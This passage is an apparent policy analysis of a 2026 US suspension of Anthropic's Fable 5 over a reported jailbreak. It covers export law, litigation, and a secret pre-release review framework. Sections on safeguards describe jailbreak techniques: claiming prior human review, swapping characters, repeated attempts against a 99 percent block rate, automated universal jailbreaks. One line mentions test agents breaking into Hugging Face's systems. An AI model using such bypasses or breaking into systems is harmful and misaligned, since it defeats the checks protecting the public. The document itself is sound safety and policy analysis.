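Anthropic published its own account on the night of the shutdown, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It said that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company said it had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor flaws that were already known. It argued that other public models could find them without a jailbreak, and that recalling models for such findings would halt almost all new releases. Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe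 models, but wanted a law with a transparent process based on technical facts.

Both accounts are consistent with Anthropic having refused to take the model down. They differ on how serious the flaw was and on what the government had offered. Sacks described a choice between repair and withdrawal, while Anthropic's source described an order to withdraw within 90 minutes. Anthropic could not realistically have repaired the flaw in that time, since the two sides took 18 days to reach the point where the controls could end. But it could have paused the model temporarily, and it did not explain in either of its statements why it didn't offer to.

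Anthropic's first statement was also milder than its second. On June 12 Anthropic mentioned only the discovery of minor flaws, but on June 30 it acknowledged that the model had also written exploit code. Anthropic may not have had all the evidence on June 12, though it said then that it had reviewed what it believed was the report behind the order.

Semafor reported a more serious allegation, that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. As Nolan notes, Semafor could not tell what the suspicion was based on, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised it with the company. Good evidence of such use would have justified much of the hurry, but officials did not present any publicly.

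Some observers suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon, but Sacks denied any connection. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made that denial harder to believe by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models posed no comparable threat because none had reached Mythos's level. This fit UK AISI's tests that spring, in which Mythos Preview was well ahead of other models at attacking networks. The threat in June, however, depended on how much of that ability the jailbreak released.

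Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States lacks both a trusted process for evaluating such problems and proportionate remedies for them. For example, officials could have asked Anthropic to block all cybersecurity requests for a week while specialists examined the report. That would have inconvenienced security engineers but left the model available to everyone else.

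### Amazon's interests

Amazon had several reasons to care about Fable 5. It is a major investor in Anthropic, supplies the company with computing power, resells its models and develops competing ones. It also belongs to Project Glasswing.

Amazon had conflicting interests. The shutdown hurt Anthropic, which Amazon partly owns, and took a popular product off Amazon's cloud, so it is hard to dismiss the report as an attempt to damage a rival. But Amazon's own models might have won customers while Anthropic's best one was unavailable. Amazon's reputation with the government agencies that buy its cloud services might also have suffered if it had stayed quiet and someone had then used the jailbreak in an attack. Amazon's motives don't show whether the report was right. The same is true of the other companies that called, whose interests are harder to judge because their names are not public.

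Amazon's role also depends on whether the government approached it first. If not, Amazon was a competitor making a complaint rather than an outside tester. Politico quoted a source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice about security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Bessent, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*. Bessent was already involved with Mythos because large banks planned to use it. CAISI would have been a more natural choice, since its staff could try the technique and compare the results with other models. Security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the maker first and allow time to fix it, but it is not clear whether Amazon did so.

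Connor Leahy, the US director of the campaign group ControlAI, told Axios that regulation should never come from industry, just as a sport separates its referee from the players. Amazon's report could still be good evidence by that standard if someone without a stake in the result judged it. Commerce made its own technical assessment, but the public has not seen it.

### How Fable 5's safeguards work

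Anthropic did not expect any one safeguard to stop all misuse, so it combined refusal training with safety classifiers that check what a user asks and what the model writes. It also kept customers' data for 30 days so staff could look for patterns of misuse. In the month before the launch, it moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on the problem.

If three safeguards each missed one dangerous request in ten, and their failures were unrelated, only one request in a thousand would get past all three. In practice, their failures are less independent, because an attacker looks for wording that beats them all. So it helps to review past conversations, which can reveal a successful attack that the checks made during the conversation missed, although by then the user may have what they wanted.

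Cybersecurity makes the classifiers' job unusually hard, because attackers and defenders ask many of the same questions. In early July Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should do with four kinds of request:

- **Prohibited uses**, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water system, help attackers far more than defenders. The classifiers should block them all.
- **High-risk dual uses** include breaking into systems, writing exploits and finding flaws that other widely available models can't find. Professionals do this work with permission every day, but Anthropic blocks it until it has better ways to tell who is asking.
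- **Low-risk dual uses** include scanning publicly accessible systems and finding flaws that other tools already detect. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but blocks a large share as a precaution.
- **Benign uses** include debugging, installing updates and fixing known flaws. The classifiers sometimes block these by mistake.

A classifier can't sort every request correctly, so Anthropic sets it to block some that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this precaution a safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

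A wider margin also blocks more harmless requests. Suppose that users send a million requests, of which 100 are dangerous. With a narrow margin, the classifier catches 90 of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of the rest, or about 1,000. With a wide margin, it catches 99 but wrongly blocks 2 percent, or about 20,000. The company stops nine more dangerous requests but refuses about 19,000 more harmless ones. That may well be worthwhile if one of the nine would have led to an attack on a power grid.

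The margin also affects how much a jailbreak matters. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that Anthropic blocks mainly out of caution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic says it expects people to keep finding minor and narrow jailbreaks, and that making any model fully resistant is probably impossible. It classed the Amazon finding, and every other jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30, as minor.

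That is less certain because Anthropic lists writing exploits as a high-risk use, which its classifiers should block, and Amazon's researchers once got Fable 5 to write one. The exploit may have been trivial, as Anthropic maintains, but in that instance the technique got past more than the company's margin for harmless requests.

### What the tests of the Amazon finding show

Anthropic gave weaker models the tasks in Amazon's report. Its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic named in its exploit test, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

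This is good evidence that the answers in the report gave an attacker little that was new, but it doesn't show what the technique would have produced on harder targets. If Amazon's researchers tried only simple software, weaker models would naturally match the results, even if the technique could also have made Fable 5 find flaws that those models couldn't. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but its published account doesn't include results from harder software, the number of attempts each model needed, or how much help the testers gave.

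Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with it. She said the researchers had found flaws by asking questions that ordinary defenders would ask, and that all AI models need to answer such questions. Anthropic chose to show her the report, so she was not an independent reviewer, but she judged the report itself rather than Anthropic's description of it.

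Anthropic then trained a new classifier with the government's help. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, and Anthropic says the answers that still get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The company did not give the number of tests. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the true rate was above 99 percent would take about 300 tests, even if the classifier blocked every attempt. The figure also covers only that technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier blocks others.

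A 99 percent block rate also protects less if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 1 percent chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic could notice the attempts and close the account before one succeeded, so the block rate alone doesn't measure the protection.

When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws. If Anthropic's comparison is right, users often lose little from the repair, because Opus 4.8 helps them instead. That supports the view that the original finding was minor. It also makes the repair a weak reason for lifting the controls, unless officials had evidence that the repair stopped something more dangerous.

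The new classifier wrongly blocks routine coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic did not say how many more requests it blocks, so the public can't compare the added protection with the added disruption to legitimate work. A programmer whose request goes to Opus 4.8 still gets an answer, though from a less capable model.

According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, so it had no obvious reason to flatter the company. But the public knows of this judgement only through Anthropic, and has not seen the tests behind it or learned which models were used for comparison. As Anthropic describes it, the judgement also covers the safeguards in place when Commerce acted, which is awkward for the government, though strong safeguards can still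 have one serious hole.

### How well safeguards hold elsewhere

The best public comparison for these claims comes from UK AISI, whose staff attack models before and after release. Its Frontier AI Trends Report found that safeguards were improving but remained vulnerable to jailbreaks. Computer Weekly reported that the institute had bypassed the safeguards of every system it tested, but that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over several model generations.

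*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that it took about five hours to get help with biological misuse but ten minutes to get other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Across models, general ability explained less than a tenth of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, so developers can't assume that a more capable model will be safer and have to build the protection separately.

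Davies leads the UK AISI team that carries out these attacks. In May 2026 the team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That much expert work is enough to deter a casual user but not a foreign intelligence service. Attack methods are also improving, and in February 2026 UK AISI introduced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

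Anthropic says that UK AISI, the US government and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 before its launch without finding a universal jailbreak. That is encouraging, given how quickly earlier systems were broken, but the significance of those hours depends on how many testers there were and how skilled they were. By late November, UK AISI's red team had not listed a study of Fable 5's safeguards among its publications.

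Four weeks after Fable 5 returned, FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, published an outside comparison. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated what it would cost an attacker to make each of four models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, while the estimates for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each under $300. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 after the repair, so the result can't show how strong the safeguards were on June 12. Another team might also succeed where FAR.AI failed.

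Still, the comparison makes it harder to justify acting against Anthropic alone. The risk to the public depends on both a model's capabilities and its safeguards, so a weakly protected model can be more dangerous than a somewhat more capable one with strong protections. Officials looked at the models' capabilities, while Anthropic emphasised the strength of its safeguards.

### Scoring a jailbreak

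Software engineers have long had common scales for rating how serious a flaw is, but none existed for jailbreaks in June. Anthropic could therefore call the Amazon finding minor while Sacks compared it to making a cyberweapon usable. In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It rates jailbreaks from CJS-0 (for information only) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

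The scale has four parts. Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models. Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack it works on. Ease of weaponization is how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, and discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn of it. The sum of the scores sets the level, which assessors may raise if it understates the danger but may not lower. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0.

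Applied to the Amazon report, the draft gives no firm answer:

| Part of the score | Reason for a low score | Reason for a higher score | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same | Sacks said it made a cyberweapon usable | Results on harder software |
| Breadth | The model wrote exploit code in only one case | It found several flaws | The kinds of flaw and the range of software tried |
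| Ease of weaponization | Amazon's researchers needed a series of prompts | Anthropic told officials that the technique was relatively simple | The number of attempts and the skill needed |
| Discoverability | Amazon reported it to officials privately | Moussouris thought the questions were ordinary ones | Whether anyone else had found it |

On Anthropic's evidence, the capability gain is zero, so the report gets CJS-0 regardless of the other three parts of the scale. If the gain were even slightly above zero, those parts would matter, and the technique's simplicity would count toward a higher rating because a simple jailbreak is easier to find and use. Yet Anthropic cited that simplicity to reassure officials.

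So the result depends mostly on one comparison, which Anthropic made itself. The draft doesn't give an outside body the final say on a score. Gleave describes a related problem in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. In FAR.AI's experience as a tester, developers listen, but they dispute how serious a finding is, decide alone how quickly to fix it, and don't guarantee that they will act.

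Anthropic illustrates the rule of measuring a jailbreak against existing tools with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw before then would have been severe, but one that reveals it now scores zero because every scanner detects it. This makes sense for a flaw that everybody can look up, but it is less reassuring for hacking ability in general. If several developers released models with the same weakness, each could point to the others and score its own jailbreak at zero, even though attackers had become more capable.

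Anthropic invited comments and opened a programme through which researchers can report possible jailbreaks. Mitchell (2026) wrote in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that the scale was meant to help companies and governments discuss the risks. By November, the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a rating system for the wider industry, according to Ferreira (2026) in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. It considers capability gain, scope and ease of use, which closely resemble Anthropic's criteria. The proposal could give officials a common vocabulary, but it comes from an association of the companies whose models it would rate.

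### When using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department acted under the Export Administration Regulations, which cover information as well as goods. If a company shows controlled technical plans to a French engineer in its California office, the regulations treat this as an export to France, known as a deemed export. This rule allowed the directive to apply to people already in the United States.

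Anthropic received what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which is confidential and takes effect without public comment. The Commerce Department has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the method familiar but the breadth of this letter unprecedented, since it applied to every foreign national anywhere. The law firm HSF Kramer says the letter was also the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model.

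In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the legal framework plausible on its face and distinguishes three things the government might have been controlling. The model's weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself. A control on weights would affect Anthropic's foreign engineers, perhaps including people needed to repair the model, but not customers, who never receive the weights.

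It is harder to tell whether the export regulations cover the model's answers. They cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks, so an answer that helps a foreign user build one might be an export. This is the government's best argument for controlling some of what Fable 5 tells foreigners. Just Security has made a similar argument about weapons, that someone in a restricted country could try to get missile-guidance code from a public model without obtaining its weights.

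The directive went further, covering any use of the model, even a request for a recipe. Harvard Law Review gives several reasons to doubt that the law allows this. Under the regulations, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not enough. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the code. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

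The letter's citations raise further doubts. It cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including China and Russia, but the directive applied equally to a Canadian software developer and did not say which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The letter also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. That law is better suited to a new kind of product, but it doesn't settle whether using a model is an export.

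Commerce could reply that access to a model is equivalent to a release because users can copy the model from its answers, a process called distillation. But the regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make a chat a controlled release.

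Commerce could also argue that it had to ban all access because Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. As Rozenshtein observes, the legal question would then depend on the factual dispute about the safeguards. If CAISI did find the original safeguards extraordinarily strong, the argument for a complete ban is much weaker.

Congress's actions don't help the government much. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. The House would have had little need for the bill if existing law clearly covered such use, but the vote is only modest evidence of what the law means, because the House may also pass a bill to remove doubt.

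One of the weaker objections to the order relies on an exemption in the regulations for software that a company has already distributed widely. Harvard Law Review suggests that this exemption might cover Fable 5, but Anthropic had given users access to the model without distributing the software itself. It is hard to argue both that users never received the model and that Anthropic had already published it.

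Sanctions law would not have been an easy substitute. It covers some cloud services, as in the restrictions on Russia, but it protects the exchange of "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. On the arguments made so far, the government had a good claim to control the weights, a reasonable one to control certain answers, and a weak one to stop every foreign national from using the model.

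### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic did not test these arguments in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, which makes software for lawyers, sued the federal government in Washington on June 23. The company is based in the United States but has Canadian developers working from Canada, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion said it had lost its main tool for developing its product and could not regain the ground it was losing to competitors.

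MLex reported in *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and said the government had exceeded its powers under the export-control and emergency-powers statutes. Legion also argued that the model and its answers were informational materials. It asked the judge to cancel the directive, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Mealey's reported in *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic's Top-Line AI Restored* (2026) that Legion wanted its access back in the meantime.

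The government lifted the controls seven days after Legion sued. There is no report of a ruling in the case. Federal courts usually dismiss a case as moot once the disputed order has ended and the plaintiff no longer needs relief. One exception covers disputes that are likely to happen again to the same party and would end too quickly for a court to decide. Legion could argue that an 18-day order was too short for a court to review, but it would also have to show that it was likely to lose another model the same way.

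Anthropic had far more at stake than Legion and more evidence about the jailbreak. It also had strong reasons to negotiate, because its best product would have stayed offline during a lawsuit and it was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. HSF Kramer concluded that cooperation may bring companies faster and better results than litigation. That is sensible advice for a single developer, but if every developer follows it, no court will decide whether the government can use export controls this way.

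The government can therefore rely on the threat without sending another letter. Executive Order 14409, issued ten days before the directive, had described federal review of new models as voluntary, but an administration official now told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the government. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that developers now needed permission to release such a model.

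## May to December 2026: federal review before release

On May 5, 2026, five weeks before it took Fable 5 offline, the Commerce Department announced a gentler way of checking dangerous models. Its testing centre, CAISI, said that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it examine their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed the first such agreements in August 2024, had recently renegotiated theirs. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) concluded that every major American lab now took part, although Meta was not among the five companies it named.

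### What CAISI tests

Under the agreements, developers let CAISI use models that aren't yet public, sometimes with reduced safeguards. If a fully protected model refuses to write an attack, testers can't tell whether it can't write one or has only been trained not to. A less protected version shows them what an attacker could get by jailbreaking the model or stealing its weights. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) gives a similar reason for switching off a model's classifiers, which might otherwise block the behaviour the British testers wanted to measure.

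Testing a model with its safeguards on shows how hard they are to get past. In earlier work with Anthropic, CAISI found that a user could defeat a model's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed the request, or by swapping some characters for others. Anthropic then fixed both weaknesses.

By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models. That is roughly two a month since its first pre-release test in autumn 2024. The total doesn't show how many led a developer to change or delay a model.

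CAISI is in a weak position to do this job. It has no permanent legal standing, so a commerce secretary can rename it or redirect its work, as Howard Lutnick did in 2025. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, gave up his Anthropic shares and moved across the country to run it. White House officials pushed him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, which was fighting the Pentagon in court. Chris Fall replaced him. Conflicts of interest are a fair concern in a testing body, but most people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for one of a few companies. A strict rule against such ties would leave CAISI with few candidates.

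The Congressional Research Service notes that the first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

### The steps in the June order

Some officials wanted more than CAISI's agreements provided. In early May the White House was considering an order that would give government a formal role in vetting all new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). One group of officials wanted first access to each model but no power to block its release. In a letter reported by Axios, more than 60 of President Trump's political allies, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, went further and urged him to test and approve the most powerful models before release.

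Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, stayed close to the first-access idea. Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with five steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, the civilian agency that defends federal networks) develop classified tests of how well a model can hack, and set a threshold.
2. The NSA's director decides which models pass the threshold and so become covered frontier models, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others at the Pentagon.
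3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered.
4. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

In the order's text, the 30 days come before release to the partners, although many news reports described them as coming before public release. If a developer plans to give a covered model to a group of banks on October 1, the government could have it from September 1. If the banks then need a month to fix their systems, the public gets the model in November. The order does not limit the time between release to the partners and public release.

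The order's threshold is also based only on hacking ability, so it would exclude a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at attacking software.

Subsection (c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. This clause limits what officials may do under section 3, but it does not restrict their use of other laws, such as the export controls Commerce used to shut down Fable 5 ten days after the signing. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system anyway, because the order invokes no statute that would support one.

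The NSA is a reasonable choice to set the threshold, since it employs many of the government's best hackers and knows what foreign intelligence services can already do. But it also breaks into foreign networks, so it has its own use for a model that finds flaws. The order does not name CAISI, which had done the 40 assessments. Commerce has only a consulting role, through the director of the standards agency that houses CAISI.

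The Congressional Research Service says the process could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or 30 days is too short to find the problem. It also warns that collecting sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems would give hackers an attractive target.

Section 2 of the order covers use of the models. Homeland Security is to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Treasury is to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Without that coordination, ten companies might use their scarce computing time to scan the same program. Four agencies launched a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE in July, but according to a lawsuit described in Protect Democracy's *Office of the National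 Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), the public has seen only a short press release about it. In its request for the next budget, the Treasury had not specifically asked for money to run a clearinghouse.

On June 5, Trump also signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs defence and intelligence agencies to work with industry to make the best frontier models "broadly available to national security professionals". Any AI those agencies adopt must be reliable and controllable. They must also help companies protect their data centres. Within one week, the president had given the same part of government the job of judging new models and made it more eager to buy them.

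### From 90 days to 30

A version of the order that Trump was due to sign on May 21 would have given the government up to 90 days with each model. The Washington lobbying firm BGR says he rejected it hours before the ceremony, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. Some people in the industry had wanted 14 days, and the signed order allowed 30.

According to ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*, the 90-day period would have let the Pentagon study models with strong hacking skills, secure its own systems and warn other organisations of the flaws it found. Cutting the period to 30 days could hurt defenders. Under the assumptions that gave a three-month head start a 57 percent chance of working in Commey's model, a 30-day head start would have only about a 27 percent chance. However, trusted partners may get further time after the government's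 30 days, which would make up part of the difference.

The companies also had a good argument against a long wait. While a developer holds a finished model for three months, a competitor, perhaps a Chinese one outside the review process, may release a better model. The wait also keeps the model from defenders who are not on any early-access list.

BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter period a minor win for the industry and said the order was otherwise practically the same as the May draft. The industry's larger fear, that a voluntary system would become mandatory, remained. BGR also noted that the draft had the agencies consult the director of the standards agency directly, while the signed order had them go through the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Before the end of June, Lutnick was discussing an unreleased model with the head of OpenAI.

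### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

OpenAI had been showing its next model, GPT-5.6, to officials for about a month before its launch, including at meetings that its chief executive, Sam Altman, held at the White House in early June. In the last week of June, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked the company to give the model only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. (The White House's April objection to Anthropic had concerned more users for a model already in limited release.)

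Altman discussed the model with Lutnick on June 24. According to a source quoted by Axios, Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had "tested and approved" it. Section 3 of the order does not require approval. The same source said the government had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities, and that it wanted to know whether the safeguards were good enough.

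On June 26 OpenAI gave about 20 companies access to all three versions of GPT-5.6: Sol, the most powerful; Terra; and Luna, which cost a fifth as much as Sol. OpenAI had expected to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*.

OpenAI's own wording was softer. It said it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, and described sending names to officials, who gave feedback. Government records support the stronger description. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reported that in October officials listed 28 messages to AI companies identifying partners "cleared" for early access to a covered model. The earliest is dated June 25, the day before OpenAI's preview began, but it may have concerned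 Anthropic's Mythos 5 rather than OpenAI's model, since the government restored some American organisations' access to Mythos 5 on June 26.

The public evidence about GPT-5.6's dangers came mostly from OpenAI. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes tests in which Sol looked for ways to attack the Firefox and Chrome browsers. It found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one, so OpenAI concluded that it fell short of the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety framework. OpenAI also spent 700,000 GPU hours, or about three days on 10,000 chips, on automated attacks against its own protections. It planned two more weeks of attacks by human testers before the general release. In risky conversations, a larger model would review what Sol had written and could withhold it.

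OpenAI had described Sol as competitive with Mythos on an important hacking test while using about a third as many tokens. Sol was also much cheaper per token, so the same work would have cost less than a tenth as much as with Mythos Preview at its April list price. That saving would help criminals as much as small security firms, so officials had a reason to look closely at Sol even if Mythos 5 was slightly more capable.

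GPT-5.6 went on general sale on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. The government did not publish its own test results or say what had satisfied it.

### Whether OpenAI could have refused

OpenAI presented its cooperation as voluntary, and some evidence supports that. It had begun showing officials the model before Commerce acted against Anthropic, and no official is known to have threatened OpenAI with export controls. The company also said it was agreeing because this was the strongest path to a wide release within weeks.

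But when OpenAI agreed, Fable 5 had been offline for two weeks, and Altman had just spoken to the cabinet secretary who sent the order. Officials did not need to mention export controls for OpenAI to understand what might follow if it refused. The company also criticized the arrangement, saying such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from ordinary users and many of the people who defend networks.

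The threat might not have survived in court. Under the regulations, it is doubtful that using a model from abroad counts as an export. Commerce could have tried to add the model itself to its list of controlled technology, but Harvard Law Review considers that unlikely to work, since the list entry for model weights belonged to the diffusion rule that the administration abandoned in 2025. Just Security expected courts to stop any licensing scheme that lacked a plausible statutory basis. These weaknesses help only a developer that can withstand the wait for a ruling, because Commerce can take a product off the market in an afternoon, far sooner than a court is likely to rule.

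How the government treats a company that refuses a request is a good test of whether the request is voluntary. Anthropic refused in June and lost two products the same day. On that evidence, OpenAI cooperated under pressure, even if it would have agreed to much of the plan anyway. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* likewise calls the system "voluntary" in name only. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration and now a critic of it, told Fortune that the country had had an informal licensing regime since Mythos, with no consistent rules.

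The pressure may still have been worth it, since the delay was only two weeks and gave human testers time to attack the safeguards before everyone had the model. However, because OpenAI agreed, officials never had to issue a decision, name a law or give reasons. Companies left off the list therefore had as little to appeal against as those waiting for Mythos in the spring.

### A framework few people have read

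OpenAI had called its limited preview a short-term step until the government finished the process that the June order required. On August 3, a White House official said the voluntary framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor was told that, before a White House meeting on August 4, those companies and Meta had not yet seen details. Both reports could be right if the text changed after the companies commented.

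At the meeting, officials went through the framework with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and some smaller companies. They said they would not publish it, and only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Five weeks later, Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that only a few people had seen the text.

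What the public knows comes from people who attended the August briefings and spoke to Axios:

- The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it defines neither of those terms clearly.
- Officials encouraged companies to hand over models close to their final form, rather than early versions.
- The government's review lasts up to 30 days, in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses the model.
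- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office in charge.
- Nothing in the framework restricts open models once they are out.

The term "national security risks" is undefined and could cover far more than the hacking ability the order addresses. If it includes biological weapons, the framework closes a serious gap in the order, but companies can't be sure that it does. A developer deciding in January what to train for a June release needs to know whether a 30-day review will apply.

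Testing a nearly finished model makes the results more accurate, because late training can change what a model can do. But by then the developer's own staff may have used the model for months. A company that never plans to release a model has no date from which to count the 30 days, so the process may not cover internal deployment. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems during OpenAI's tests ran partly on an unreleased model.

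Axios reported that during the review, "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, took this to mean the developer's own employees. If so, it would be the first known federal limit on internal deployment, though it would last at most a month. The phrase could also mean government employees, which would fit the order better, since the order calls for protection against insiders when the government has a company's model. Publishing the seven-page text would settle which reading is correct.

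Spreading the review across several offices brings in more expertise but makes it harder to tell who is responsible. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross thought in June that the Treasury had become too involved in AI, and his clash with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was getting worse. If two officials disagree about a model, neither the developer nor the people affected can tell from public information whose view would prevail.

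### Who objected

Companies that officials had not briefed had to choose between volunteering for a review without knowing its terms and staying out, which risked making them look less safe than rivals that had taken part. People in the industry told Semafor that some might stay out because they knew too little. Smaller developers also feared that customers would prefer "government-approved" models from the largest companies. Many of these developers have models too weak for the framework to cover, so for now they lose little by missing the review. They still need to know the framework's capability threshold, because a company whose models are approaching it must plan for the cost of a review.

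Twenty-eight organisations asked Trump on September 9 to publish the framework. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), brought together groups that rarely agree about regulation, including Americans for Prosperity and Public Citizen. They accepted that the government might have to keep some parts confidential, but asked for the standards, the requirements and an explanation of how the process worked. They also pointed out that Congress was trying to write its own rules for frontier models without having seen the administration's.

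Others objected for different reasons. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, thought the administration was producing something more burdensome than Biden's rules. The Cato Institute (2026) complained that outsiders would not know the criteria or which companies were taking part. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who wants controls on AI, called the decision "baffling" and rejected the idea of "secret, voluntary rules". This unusual alliance probably arose because people who want less regulation and people who want more both need to see the rules before they can argue about them.

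### The administration's reasons for secrecy

In August, the White House did not answer when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private. The official who announced the framework's completion told Axios that the government would not "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it was unclassified. That was an odd reason to give, because it suggested that the framework contained no national secrets.

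Fuller reasons came out through a lawsuit. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested the framework's text on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records, and sued on September 1. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) says the group also wanted to know which companies took part and the framework's legal basis. By mid-September the government had sent 132 pages of records. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the psychologist and AI critic Marcus (2026) clarified that he meant "very partly".

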